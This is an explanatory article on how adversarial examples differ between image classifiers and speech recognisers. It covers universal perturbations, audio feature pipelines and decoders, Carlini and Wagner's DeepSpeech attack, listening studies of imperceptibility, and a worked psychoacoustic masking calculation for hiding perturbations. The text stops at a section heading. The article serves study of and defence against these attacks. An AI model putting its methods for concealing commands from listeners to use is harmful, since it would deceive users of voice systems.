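# How adversarial examples differ between images and audio

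## Adversarial examples, and how images and sound reach a neural network

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, usually very slightly, to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. For example, an attacker can shift a photograph's pixel values by amounts that a viewer hardly sees, so that a classifier that labelled the original correctly gives the altered version a different label. Neural networks that process sound have the same weakness. If an attacker adds a faint noise to a recording, a speech recogniser (a model that turns speech into text) can output a sentence that nobody spoke.

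Researchers studied adversarial examples in images first, and far more than in audio, so most of the theory of why they exist comes from work on images. That theory may not all apply to audio, because sound is converted into network input differently and the network's output often takes a different form.

### Perturbations, access and transfer

An adversarial perturbation is a small change r that an attacker adds to an input x so that the model's answer, f(x + r), is wrong. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce a specific answer that the attacker chose beforehand. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) give the example of a recording of the word "lock" in *SoK*, their survey of attacks on speech systems. An untargeted attack succeeds if the transcript contains anything else, while a targeted attack might have to produce "open". They expect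 "clock" to be an easier target than "open" because it is closer to "lock".

Attackers usually find r with the same mathematics that trains the network. During training, an algorithm calculates how the model's error would change with each weight, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input in many small steps until the model gives the wrong answer. A penalty on the size of r keeps the change small.

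This calculation requires the weights. An attacker who knows the weights and every other detail of the system has white-box access. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs. Speech systems allow many levels of access between these two because they have several parts (noise removal, feature extraction, the network, and the step that assembles the text), and an attacker may know some but not others.

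A black-box attacker can estimate the missing calculation from many queries. Alternatively, the attacker can make the perturbation on a surrogate model, an accessible model that does the same job, and then try it on the real target. If it works there too, the perturbation transfers. Abdullah and colleagues call transfer a cornerstone of most attacks on images, since the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the target model.

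### Decision boundaries and universal perturbations

Much of the theory treats an input of d numbers as a point in d-dimensional space, which a classifier divides into regions, one or more for each class. The decision boundary is the surface where the classifier's answer changes. The smallest perturbation that changes the answer goes straight to the nearest point on this boundary and meets the boundary at a right angle. The input is vulnerable in directions where the boundary is close. In most directions the boundary is far away, so random noise of the same size as that perturbation usually leaves the answer unchanged.

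An ordinary perturbation belongs to one input. A universal perturbation is a single fixed change that makes the model fail on most of the inputs it is added to. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, gave the definition that later work on both images and sound has used. For inputs x drawn from some natural collection, such as photographs, the perturbation v has to meet two conditions:

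1. ‖v‖ ≤ ξ
2. P( f(x + v) ≠ f(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

The first condition limits the size of v. The double bars stand for a norm, which reduces a list of numbers to one. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The second condition sets the minimum share of inputs on which adding v must change the answer. With δ = 0.2, that share is 80%.

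To find such a v, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues start from zero and go through a sample of images. Whenever the current v fails to change an image's label, their algorithm computes the smallest addition to v that would move that image across the boundary, adds it, and scales the result back if its size exceeds ξ. In one setting, they let no pixel value change by more than 10, while the largest value in an image averaged about 250. A single v still changed the labels of most images outside the sample.

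The second condition compares the model's new answer with its old one and does not use the true label. The fooling rate, the share of inputs whose predicted class changes, works the same way, so a photograph that the model already misclassified counts as fooled if it moves to another wrong class. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano's *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations* applied the definition to spoken commands but computed fooling rates only on clips that the model had at first classified correctly. Fooling rates from different papers may therefore not be directly comparable.

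### A picture goes in as it is

Image classifiers commonly take an input of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Software crops or resizes the photograph to this size, and the first layer of the network receives the numbers more or less unchanged. Abdullah and colleagues note that image classifiers almost always work on raw pixels. A change to a pixel value therefore reaches the network as the same change. If an attacker adds one perturbation to two photographs, the network's input shifts by the same amount both times, except at pixels that were already fully black or fully white.

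The classifier outputs a probability for each possible class. ImageNet, the photograph collection used in most of this research, has 1,000 classes. The picture gets a single label, the class with the highest probability.

### A second of speech goes through several conversions

A microphone records changes in air pressure, and the digital recording is a waveform, a list of pressure samples over time. At the usual rate, one second of speech is 16,000 samples. For example, the classifier that Vadillo and colleagues studied sorts one-second clips into twelve classes.

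The first step cuts the waveform into frames of 20 milliseconds, or 320 samples. A new frame starts every 10 milliseconds, so neighbouring frames overlap by half, and one second of audio yields 99 frames. A Fourier transform then measures the strength of each frequency in each frame. It returns 512 values per frame, but only 257 carry information, because the second half mirrors the first for a real-valued signal. The resulting spectrogram is a table of 99 rows and 257 columns that holds the energy at each frequency in each frame.

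Many systems shrink this table further, into mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). The mel scale imitates human hearing, which separates low pitches more finely than high ones. A standard formula converts a frequency of f hertz to 2595 × log₁₀(1 + f/700) mels. The step from 1,000 to 2,000 hertz is about 520 mels, but the step from 7,000 to 8,000 hertz is only about 140, so the high frequencies get fewer and wider bands. The algorithm adds up the energy in each band and takes the logarithm, because perceived loudness grows more slowly than physical intensity. Finally, the discrete cosine transform condenses each frame into a few dozen coefficients. Vadillo and colleagues keep 40 per frame, so their network receives a table of 99 × 40 = 3,960 numbers, compared with 16,000 in the waveform.

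| Stage | Image | One second of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input | 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 pixel values | 16,000 samples |
| Fixed conversion | none beyond resizing and rescaling | spectrogram of 99 × 257 = 25,443 values, often reduced to MFCCs of 99 × 40 = 3,960 |
| Output | one label | one label, or a sequence of characters or tokens |

Engineers set these formulas by hand, and the network learns only what comes after them. The conversion discards information. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* that different recordings can end up with the same or nearly the same features. Some attacks exploit this with sounds that are gibberish to a listener but have features that match those of a spoken command.

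Less obviously, the logarithm makes a perturbation's effect depend on how much energy the frequency band already contains. Suppose a perturbation adds one unit of energy to a band. In a loud frame, where the band has 100 units, the base-ten logarithm rises by about 0.004. In a quiet frame, where the band has one unit, it rises by 0.3, about seventy times as much. The same waveform perturbation therefore changes the features differently for every clip, which does not happen with pixels.

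The chain varies between systems. Neural networks cope well with the overlapping information that the last MFCC step removes, and Chen and colleagues report that many newer recognisers stop one step earlier, at the logarithm of the mel bands. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, is one of these. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explains that Whisper takes sound in 30-second segments and computes 80 mel bands over 25-millisecond windows spaced 10 milliseconds apart. A few models skip the fixed formulas. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, wav2vec 2.0, which passes the raw waveform to layers that learn their own features.

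### What comes out: a label, characters or tokens

Vadillo and colleagues' sound classifier assigns each clip to one of twelve classes: ten command words such as "yes", "left" and "stop", plus "silence" and "unknown". Its output works just like an image classifier's.

A speech recogniser cannot work that way, because it would need a separate class for every possible sentence. Instead, it builds the text from small pieces. This is awkward to train because the data pair recordings with transcripts but don't mark which moment of the recording belongs to which letter, as Hannun explains in *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (2017).

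Connectionist temporal classification, or CTC, is one solution to the problem. For each frame, the network assigns a probability to every character and to a "blank", written ε, which stands for no character. Merging repeated characters and then deleting the blanks turns a string of frame outputs into text. The string a a b ε ε b becomes "abb", because the blanks between the two b's keep them from merging. Many strings can produce the same text, and the probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all those strings.

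Summing over strings can change which transcript is most likely. If a network gives "a" a probability of 0.4 and the blank (ε) 0.6 in each of two frames, the most likely single string is two blanks, at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which produces an empty transcript. But three strings produce the text "a" (a a, a ε and ε a), and their combined probability is 0.16 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.64. A greedy decoder looks only for the most likely string, so it outputs an empty transcript. Beam search keeps several candidates and has a better chance of finding the "a". The same network can therefore give different transcripts with different decoders, and an attack designed for one decoder may fail on another.

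In CTC, the network may use neighbouring sound to classify a frame, but Tabrej and colleagues explain that the probability of a character does not depend on the characters already output. Many CTC systems therefore add a separate language model to favour plausible word sequences.

Whisper is autoregressive, which means that it writes its transcript one token at a time and each token depends on the ones before it. (A token is a word or a fragment of a word.) One part of the network, the encoder, turns the spectrogram into an internal summary. A second part, the decoder, gives a probability for every possible next token in view of that summary and of the text so far:

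P(text | sound) = P(y₁ | sound) × P(y₂ | y₁, sound) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, sound) × …

The first tokens specify the language and whether to transcribe or translate, and a special token marks the end of the transcript. Radford and colleagues call the decoder an "audio-conditional language model" and train it to use earlier text to resolve unclear sound. If an attacker changes an early token, it therefore becomes part of the context for every token after it.

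### Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, showed how much control an attacker can have over the output of a CTC-based speech recogniser. Their goal was to make it transcribe any recording as any phrase. An earlier targeted attack, Houdini (2017), worked only when the target phrase sounded like the original, and the "hidden voice commands" before that were new noises rather than small changes to an existing recording.

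They attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, to which they had white-box access. It computes mel features for 50 frames a second and outputs a character distribution for each frame. They took 100 recordings from Common Voice and picked ten wrong target phrases at random for each. An optimiser then adjusted the whole waveform at once, using gradients computed back through the network and the feature extraction to the individual samples. An attack counted as successful only if the transcription matched the target phrase exactly. It succeeded for every pair of recording and phrase, with a perturbation on average 31 decibels quieter than the recording, roughly the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking.

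They could also make the recogniser transcribe classical music as speech, though this took a somewhat louder perturbation (20 decibels below the music). Making it write nothing was easiest, and took a quieter perturbation than any phrase did.

They had little interest in untargeted attacks, because a single misspelt word counts as a success and hardly helps an attacker. Speech researchers have since mostly required an attack to produce either a chosen phrase or a transcript with a large share of its words wrong.

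On images, a single step in the direction that changes the model's error fastest is often enough, which had been used to argue that networks behave almost linearly near an ordinary input. Carlini and Wagner found that on DeepSpeech the single step produced untargeted errors but no chosen phrase. The error fell at first and then stopped falling. They attribute this to the feature extraction and the many rounds of recurrent layers, which feed each frame's result into the next. They call the evidence preliminary, which seems right for one recogniser, but it was an early sign that results from images might not fully carry over to audio.

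Adding a little random noise to the finished recording made the attack fail, unless the attacker had prepared for the noise by using a louder perturbation. None of the examples still worked after being played through a loudspeaker and recorded again.

Carlini and Wagner left four questions open: whether such attacks could work over the air, whether universal perturbations exist for audio, whether audio examples transfer, and which defences from images would help. The universal perturbation they had in mind would make any recording transcribe as one chosen phrase, while the definition from images only requires the label to change. Transfer, as they posed it, likewise requires several recognisers to produce the same chosen phrase. Because both requirements are stricter than the image versions, the answers could be yes for images and no for speech without contradicting each other.

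### Four assumptions from images

Most work on images assumes that a change with a small norm is unnoticeable. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose ξ, their limit on the norm, on that basis and supported it with example images. There is no agreed equivalent for sound. Chen and colleagues found no adequate measure of how people perceive an added perturbation, and the ear's sensitivity depends on pitch and on what other sounds are playing.

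A second assumption concerns geometry. The main explanation for universal perturbations is that different images share vulnerable directions, which researchers can find in the raw pixels. Researchers can look for such directions in at least three representations of sound (waveform, spectrogram and MFCCs), and Vadillo and colleagues did not get the same results in all of them.

The definitions above also assume that each input has one label. This is true of a clip with a single command word, but a transcript can be wrong in one letter or in every word, so knowing only that it changed reveals very little about the size of the error. The attacker also may not know in advance when the words will arrive.

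Finally, image researchers expect attacks made on one network to transfer to others. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made a universal perturbation on VGG-19, and it changed more than half of the labels on each of the five other networks they tried. For speech, two surveys written at about the same time disagree. Abdullah and colleagues found that optimised attacks almost never transferred, even between two copies of one recogniser trained separately on the same data. Chen and colleagues transferred attacks from DeepSpeech to commercial recognisers whose design and training data they did not know.

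## How the size of a change is measured, and what people notice

Papers on adversarial examples often call a perturbation "imperceptible", but the word can mean at least four things:

- The perturbation is small in norm. This is a calculation, and nobody has to look or listen.
- People cannot tell the altered version from the original when they have both.
- People who get only the altered version, and are not looking for a change, notice nothing.
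- People notice something, such as a hiss, but put it down to an ordinary cause, such as a cheap microphone.

A perturbation can meet one of these standards and fail another. A listener who compares a hissy phone recording with a clean copy will hear the difference at once, but few people who hear only the hissy recording would suspect an attack. The victim rarely has the original for comparison.

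### Pixel limits

Image researchers usually limit the ℓ∞ norm of the change, which is the largest change to any single colour value. Each colour value in a digital photograph is a whole number from 0 to 255. The most common limit is 8/255, which lets every value change by up to 8, or about 3% of the range.

People can sometimes see the changes in adversarial images. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) found that people almost always missed the smallest changes tested, but picked out altered images at 4/255 and 8/255 with some consistency.

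The norm also doesn't measure the pattern of the change. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compared four attacks with the same limit of 16 steps per value. Ten participants each looked at 40 images, all of them altered, and had to select the 20 that seemed most altered. They selected 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another, and only about 30% from each of the remaining two. Because participants had to select half the images, the percentages rank the attacks by visibility but don't show how often people would notice each one. If the norm predicted visibility, participants should have selected about 50% of the images from each attack.

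*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) compares a picture of a handwritten digit with a noisy copy of it and with a picture of a different digit. The different digit is closer to the original than the noisy copy is under three norms: the number of changed pixels, the sum of the changes, and the ℓ2 norm. A norm adds up changes regardless of where they are, so a few strokes that turn one digit into another can measure as a smaller change than faint speckle over the whole picture.

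Many image papers now add measures that compare structure. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and local pattern, and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS feeds both images through a trained network and measures how far apart the network's internal responses are, so 0 means no difference. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), perturbations at 8/255 had an average LPIPS of 0.067, compared with 0.006 for resaving an image as a high-quality JPEG and 0.074 for trimming two pixels and resizing. *RAID* (2025), a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, has an average LPIPS of 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255. Neither paper claims that its perturbations are invisible.

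*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that automated image measures predict human perception poorly, and proposes defining imperceptibility by human ratings instead. People rate how modified each image looks, and an attack passes if its images score, on average, within 0.2 points of unmodified ones. Fazlija and colleagues tested this with 346 participants on six attacks that have no pixel limit, three that change colours and three that use image generators, and all six failed.

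In a much smaller study, *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), eight people saw one image at a time and judged whether it was original or modified. They judged 91.5% of the untouched images to be original, but only 57% of the images from the least visible attack and 11.5% from the most visible. They had no originals for comparison, but they knew to look for changes, so people with no reason to look might mistake more of the attacked images for originals.

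### Decibels

Audio researchers usually measure the perturbation relative to the recording, in decibels (dB). Every 20 dB is a factor of ten in amplitude, and 6 dB is about a factor of two. Carlini and Wagner's measure, which later speech papers adopted, compares the highest peak of the perturbation r with the highest peak of the recording x (many papers write δ for r):

dB(x) = maximum over all samples i of 20 × log₁₀|xᵢ|

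relative level = dB(r) − dB(x)

The level of an audio perturbation is measured in decibels relative to the recording. It is negative when the perturbation is quieter than the recording, and a lower number means a quieter perturbation. *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples* (Vadillo and Santana, 2020) reports that papers on speech attacks have generally treated any level below −32 dB as acceptable.

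The image limit of 8/255 is −30 dB relative to the largest possible pixel value, so the image and audio conventions allow similar ratios. But the image limit is the same for every photograph, while the audio level depends on the clip. For example, the same universal perturbation has a higher relative level when it is added to a quiet recording than to a loud one.

The peak measure uses only the largest sample from each signal. Suppose one perturbation is a one-sample click and another is a one-second hiss that reaches the same height in all 16,000 of its samples. Both have the same level by this measure, although the hiss has 16,000 times the energy (42 dB more).

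The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) takes every sample into account:

SNR = 10 × log₁₀( P(x) / P(r) )

P is the power, or average squared sample value. The recording's power is the numerator here, so a higher SNR means a quieter perturbation. At 27 dB, the limit in *TransferBreaker* (2026), the perturbation has about 1/500 of the speech's energy.

Plain SNR also counts a change of volume as noise. If a recording's amplitude is raised by 10%, the difference from the original is a tenth of the original at every sample, which gives an SNR of 20 dB. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks through the audio input of models that also take video and text, therefore uses a scale-invariant SNR. This measure sets aside the part of the altered signal that is just a louder or softer copy of the original and counts only the remainder as noise.

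### What −32 dB means in a pause

At −32 dB, the perturbation's peak is about 2.5% of the speech peak (10^(−32/20) ≈ 0.025). If the speech peaks at 0.5 on a scale where 1 is the loudest possible sample, the perturbation peaks at about 0.0126.

Now suppose that the speaker pauses and the background in the pause is only 0.001. The perturbation is then more than twelve times as high as the background:

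20 × log₁₀(0.0126 / 0.001) ≈ 22 dB

The perturbation is 32 dB below the loudest moment of the speech but 22 dB above everything else in the pause. It may be hard to hear during the speech, but the first figure alone could mislead a reader about how audible it is in the pause.

SNR over the whole clip has the same weakness, because loud speech supplies nearly all the signal power. Suppose half of a clip is speech with an average (root-mean-square) amplitude of 0.1, the other half is a pause at 0.0005, and the perturbation stays at 0.004 throughout. The SNR is about 25 dB for the whole clip but −18 dB for the pause alone, where the perturbation is much stronger than the background.

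Measurements on real attacks show the same effect. *TransferBreaker* analysed about four hours of attacked Polish speech, in which the perturbation was a steady hiss. The speech scored 0.97 out of 1 on an automated measure of intelligibility, so the words were almost as clear as before. It scored 3.0 out of about 4.5 on PESQ, an automated estimate of speech quality that compares a processed recording with its original. *TransferBreaker* attributes the lower quality score mainly to the hiss between words.

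Photographs have areas with little detail, such as a clear sky, but nearly every recording of speech has pauses, and these can be almost silent.

### Vadillo and Santana's listening study

Vadillo and Santana tested whether the −32 dB convention predicts what people hear, using a twelve-class classifier of spoken commands like the one described earlier. In early trials, perturbations made for a single clip seemed to them clearly imperceptible, so they switched to universal perturbations, which have to be stronger. Each was designed to work on every clip of one class, such as all recordings of "left". They made five per class and limited the ℓ2 norm of each to 0.1.

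By the usual decibel measure, people seemed unlikely to notice the perturbations. Their average level was below −40 dB for every class except "silence", where it was −29.5 dB because the clips are quiet. In the other eleven classes, about 90% or more of the clips had perturbations below −32 dB.

Vadillo and Santana then measured each clip in two parts, a method from their earlier *Universal adversarial examples in speech command classification* (2019). The vocal part is the continuous stretch that contains 95% of the clip's energy, and the rest is background. They also replaced the peak with the average absolute sample value:

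dB_mean(x) = 20 × log₁₀( (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |x_d|) / d )

In the vocal part, the perturbation was still well below −32 dB in almost every clip. In the background, it was above −32 dB in most clips, and in about half of them it was less than 20 dB quieter than the background.

Eighteen people then listened to the clips. Vadillo and Santana divided the recordings into quiet, medium and loud, and gave each participant clips of only one loudness, with six people per group. Each participant had two tasks:

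1. They heard 12 clips one at a time, about half of them perturbed. For each clip they named the command and rated how natural it sounded, from 1 (clearly an artificial noise) to 5 (clearly no artificial noise).
2. They did six ABX trials. In an ABX trial, the listener hears a clean clip and its perturbed version in either order, then one of the two again, and has to say which one it was. Guessing gives 50%.

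The perturbations did not make the commands harder to understand. Participants misidentified 13 of 216 commands, and 9 of those 13 clips were clean. But participants did hear the perturbations. They gave 65.5% of the clean clips a naturalness score of 4 or 5, compared with 33% of the perturbed ones.

The loudness of the original made a large difference:

| Loudness of the original | Correct in ABX trials | 95% confidence interval |
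|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 97.2% | 85–99% |
| Medium | 91.7% | 78–98% |
| Loud | 55.6% | 38–72% |

In the quiet group, 86.9% of the perturbed clips got a naturalness score of 1 or 2, compared with 14.7% of the clean clips. In the loud group, perturbed clips scored 4 or 5 slightly more often than clean clips did.

Listeners were almost always right about the quiet and medium clips, so those results are hard to dispute. The result for loud clips is less certain because it comes from 36 trials by six people, and the interval is wide enough that listeners might really be right 70% of the time. It therefore doesn't prove that the perturbations are inaudible in loud speech.

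The same researchers later ran a larger version of the study with 36 listeners (Vadillo Jueguen and Santana Hermida, 2022). They again concluded that the conventional measures are not a reliable guide to what people perceive.

They recommend measuring the vocal part and the background separately, because people hear a perturbation most easily in the background. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Command Classification*, a web page of recordings, includes an example at −32 dB by the usual measure and −8 dB by the background measure. A companion page, *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples*, has a similar example at −32 and −7 dB. These recordings have noisier backgrounds than the worked example above, so the perturbation is still a little quieter than the background, but not nearly quiet enough to be hidden.

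On the first page, the two measures differ by 12 to 27 dB depending on the recording, so a stricter limit on the usual measure would not fix the problem. A limit of −40 dB would allow one clip with a background level of −19 dB, while another clip would have to be at −50 dB on the usual measure to bring its background level down to −32 dB.

The background measure still depends only on loudness, so it doesn't account for pitch or the way one sound can mask another. In *Seeking a way of preventing audio models for AI machine learning from being fooled* (2021), an article from the researchers' university, UPV/EHU, Vadillo calls the problem open and expects different kinds of audio to need different measures.

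### Side by side, or without warning

ABX is a demanding test, because the listener has the original and knows there is a difference to find. Some perturbations come close to passing it. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Thomas and colleagues (2026) attacked programs that remove background noise from speech, and shaped each perturbation to stay where the recording would cover it. Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers with high-quality equipment each heard 12 pairs of clips, and their average accuracy was not significantly above 50%. Accuracy varied a lot between listeners, and Schwarzer and colleagues say a less cautious statistical test might have found a difference, so they call the evidence that listeners can't hear the perturbations preliminary.

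Most people who hear an attack in daily life will have no warning and no original to compare it with. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) describes a test in which 25 people heard each clip three times, with more information each time. The researchers first asked only whether anything sounded abnormal. They then revealed that the clip contained a voice and asked what words people heard. Finally, they offered eight phrases to choose from. For five of the six clips, only one or two people chose the right phrase, which is no better than guessing.

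This shows that people couldn't make out the hidden command. The first question tested whether they noticed anything odd. Papers sometimes treat the two as the same, although a strange noise may make a listener suspicious even if they don't understand a word of it.

### Audible but plausible

*On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (Travers, Licollari and colleagues, 2021) argues that attackers don't need inaudible perturbations. It studies systems that identify people by voice, such as those banks use on the phone. Staff who review a suspicious call don't have a clean copy to compare it with, so the attack only has to be plausible. The paper calls an attack plausible if people trained to spot abnormal recordings think it sounds like something that could have come through an ordinary channel, such as a noisy phone line.

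They also argue that nobody can verify true imperceptibility, because it would have to hold for every listener, every pair of headphones and every volume. Plausibility is easier to test, but it depends on the application. For example, a song with a hidden command may sound unaltered but would still be implausible as a voice login at a bank.

Travers and colleagues compared two main attacks. The baseline limits only the change to the waveform. Their own attack also penalises changes to the spectrogram, so that software that inspects the spectrogram is less likely to detect it. For the same drop in the model's accuracy, their attack changed the spectrogram half as much as the baseline did, but changed the waveform about 1.25 times as much.

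The study recruited 150 people online and kept the 119 who passed its checks. One check excluded anyone who rated a plain electronic tone as normal. Participants first heard six training clips with the expected answers, then rated 30 clips as normal, abnormal or unsure.

When no sample could change by more than 0.001, listeners rated speech altered by either attack as normal at most about five percentage points less often than unaltered speech. The new attack changed the waveform more than the baseline did, but listeners found it no less plausible.

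This holds only up to a point. When Travers and colleagues raised the limit a hundredfold, to 0.1, listeners rated the new attack abnormal 62% of the time, compared with 30% for randomly chosen unaltered recordings. But they rated the baseline attack at this limit normal slightly more often than noisy unaltered recordings. They also tended to reject perturbations that didn't suit the setting, rating commands hidden in songs abnormal 94% of the time.

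Two features of the study favour the attacks. Travers and colleagues made the attack clips from recordings they picked for low noise, while some of the unaltered clips were random or deliberately noisy. The training clips included two examples of the baseline and none of the new attack, so listeners may have been better at recognising the baseline. There is strong evidence that plausibility and inaudibility are different, but weaker evidence that the new attack sounds as natural as the baseline.

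Plausibility matters more for audio than the image convention suggests. People are used to hiss, hum and poor phone lines, and listeners in this study rated 46% of the noisy but unaltered recordings abnormal, so noise alone does not distinguish an attack from an ordinary recording.

### What current papers measure

Recent papers usually report several measures. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) uses SNR for the perturbation's power, POLQA for quality and ESTOI for intelligibility. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025), which perturbs speech to protect it from automatic transcription, adds NISQA, which estimates quality without the original audio.

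| Measure | What it estimates | Recent use |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ limit | largest change to a pixel value or sample | most image attacks |
| SSIM, LPIPS | difference in structure between two images | *RAID* |
| SNR | power of the recording relative to the perturbation | *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* |
| Scale-invariant SNR | the same, ignoring changes of volume | *SoundBreak* |
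| STOI, ESTOI | how intelligible the speech remains | *TransferBreaker* (STOI) |
| PESQ, POLQA | quality compared with the original | *TransferBreaker* (PESQ) |
| NISQA | quality without the original | *Whispering Under the Eaves* |

None of the audio measures in the table directly estimates whether a person would notice the perturbation, and the evidence on how well they match listeners' judgments is mixed. In *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) had 200 volunteers compare original and altered music in 18,000 pairs. They calculated how closely each measure's ranking of the pairs matched the listeners' ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. SNR scored 0.18 against similarity ratings and 0.26 when listeners chose the more similar of two versions. The best existing measure, which compares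 the responses of a network trained on music, scored 0.44 on the second test. A new model that Liu and colleagues trained on part of the listening data scored 0.65 on the rest.

SNR probably does better on ordinary attacks than these figures suggest, because most of the alterations were generic noise or edits, including changes of pitch and speed. If someone plays a song 5% faster, the new samples no longer line up with the old ones, so the SNR is very low even if the song sounds much the same.

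For speech, a measure called PESQ did far better. *Attacking UTMOS* (2026) tested attacks on a model that predicts how listeners would rate speech quality. Fourteen people rated 80 clips each, and PESQ scores had a correlation of 0.90 with their ratings of individual clips. But the clips covered a wide range of quality, and a measure can rank bad, fair and good recordings correctly without predicting whether anyone would notice a faint hiss. Listeners rated every kind of attacked clip differently from the originals, including the kinds meant to preserve quality.

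In *Whispering Under the Eaves*, listener ratings also put four attack methods in the same order as the measures did. Average ratings ranged from 1.16 for the worst method to 2.91 for the best, on a scale that normally runs from 1 to 5, and even the best method's perturbations were plainly audible.

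## Auditory masking, and why it suits single recordings better than universal attacks

A perturbation's audibility depends partly on its pitch and on what else is playing at that moment, and decibel measures don't account for either. Psychoacoustics, the study of how people perceive sound, describes three limits of hearing that an attacker can use.

The threshold in quiet is the lowest level at which an average listener hears a tone when nothing else is playing. A standard formula approximates it, in decibels of sound pressure, for a frequency of f hertz:

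T_q(f) = 3.64 × (f/1000)^(−0.8) − 6.5 × e^(−0.6 × (f/1000 − 3.3)²) + 0.001 × (f/1000)⁴

The threshold is about 23 dB at 100 Hz, 3 dB at 1,000 Hz and −5 dB at 3,300 Hz, where hearing is close to its most sensitive. (Zero decibels is a reference pressure near the limit of hearing rather than silence, so the threshold can be negative.)

Frequency masking occurs when a loud sound covers quieter sounds at nearby frequencies. During a loud tone at 1,000 Hz, for example, people can't hear a faint tone at 1,100 Hz that they would easily hear on its own.

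Temporal masking occurs when a loud sound covers quieter sounds of the same frequency just after it. Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) explain in *DOMPTEUR* that the ear takes up to a few hundred milliseconds to recover. A much weaker masking effect also occurs just before the loud sound starts.

MP3 encoders use these limits to select which parts of a recording to discard. An attacker can use the same calculation to find where a recording can mask added sound.

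### Computing a masking threshold

*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) gives the full calculation for frequency masking. For each short frame of the host x, the recording that will carry the perturbation, and each frequency k, the calculation gives a masking threshold θ_x(k). An added sound below this threshold should be inaudible.

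1. Spectrum. A Fourier transform measures the strength s_x(k) of each frequency in a window of N = 2,048 samples, or 128 milliseconds at the usual rate for speech. In decibels, this is p_x(k) = 10 × log₁₀ |s_x(k)/N|². A digital recording has no loudness until someone plays it, so Qin and colleagues assume one, and shift the scale to put the strongest component at 96 dB.
2. Maskers. Only peaks in the spectrum count as maskers. A peak has to be at least as strong as the frequencies on either side of it, exceed the threshold in quiet, and be the strongest component within half a Bark. The Bark scale divides the main range of hearing into 24 bands that reflect how the ear separates frequencies.
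3. Spread. Each masker raises the threshold around it. At the masker's own frequency, the threshold is L − 6.025 − 0.275b, where L is the masker's level in decibels and b is its position in Bark. Below that frequency, the threshold falls by 27 dB per Bark. Above it, the threshold falls by 27 dB per Bark for maskers up to 40 dB, and by 27 − 0.37 × (L − 40) for louder ones.
4. Sum. The contributions T_j(k) of all the maskers j and the threshold in quiet add up as power: θ_x(k) = 10 × log₁₀( 10^(T_q(k)/10) + Σ_j 10^(T_j(k)/10) ).

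The table applies these formulas to a single tone at 1,000 Hz. The frequencies in the first and last rows are one Bark below and one Bark above the tone.

| Frequency | Threshold in quiet | Threshold during a 60 dB tone | Threshold during an 80 dB tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 850 Hz | 4 dB | 25 dB | 45 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | 3 dB | 52 dB | 72 dB |
| 1,165 Hz | 3 dB | 32 dB | 59 dB |

A tone masks frequencies above it more strongly than those below it, and the difference grows as the tone gets louder. Qin and colleagues treat every masker as a pure tone. Noise-like sounds mask more than tones do, so this simplification gives a conservative threshold.

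The perturbation r then has to satisfy

p_r(k) ≤ θ_x(k) for every frequency k in every frame,

where p_r(k) is the perturbation's spectrum on the same scale as the host's. This allows a strong perturbation under a loud vowel and almost none in a silent pause.

Not every attack enforces the limit strictly. Qin and colleagues add a penalty for every decibel above the threshold, and raise its weight for as long as the attack keeps working. *E2E-VGuard* (2025), which perturbs people's recordings to protect their voices from cloning, uses a similar penalty. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) lets the perturbation exceed the threshold by a tolerance λ. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* uses a tolerance of between 0 and 40 dB.

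The tolerance matters because a strict limit makes the attack harder. Schönherr and colleagues attacked Kaldi, a widely used speech recognition toolkit, and measured the word error rate. This is the number of word edits needed to turn the transcript into the target phrase, divided by the target's length, so it can exceed 100% when the transcript has many extra words. After 500 rounds of optimisation on speech, the error was 2% with no hearing limit, 36% with a tolerance of 20 dB and 138% with no tolerance. More computation helped, and in a separate test with up to 5,000 rounds and targets short enough for the recording, at least 91 of 100 attempts succeeded in every setting, including those with no tolerance.

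### Listening tests of masked attacks

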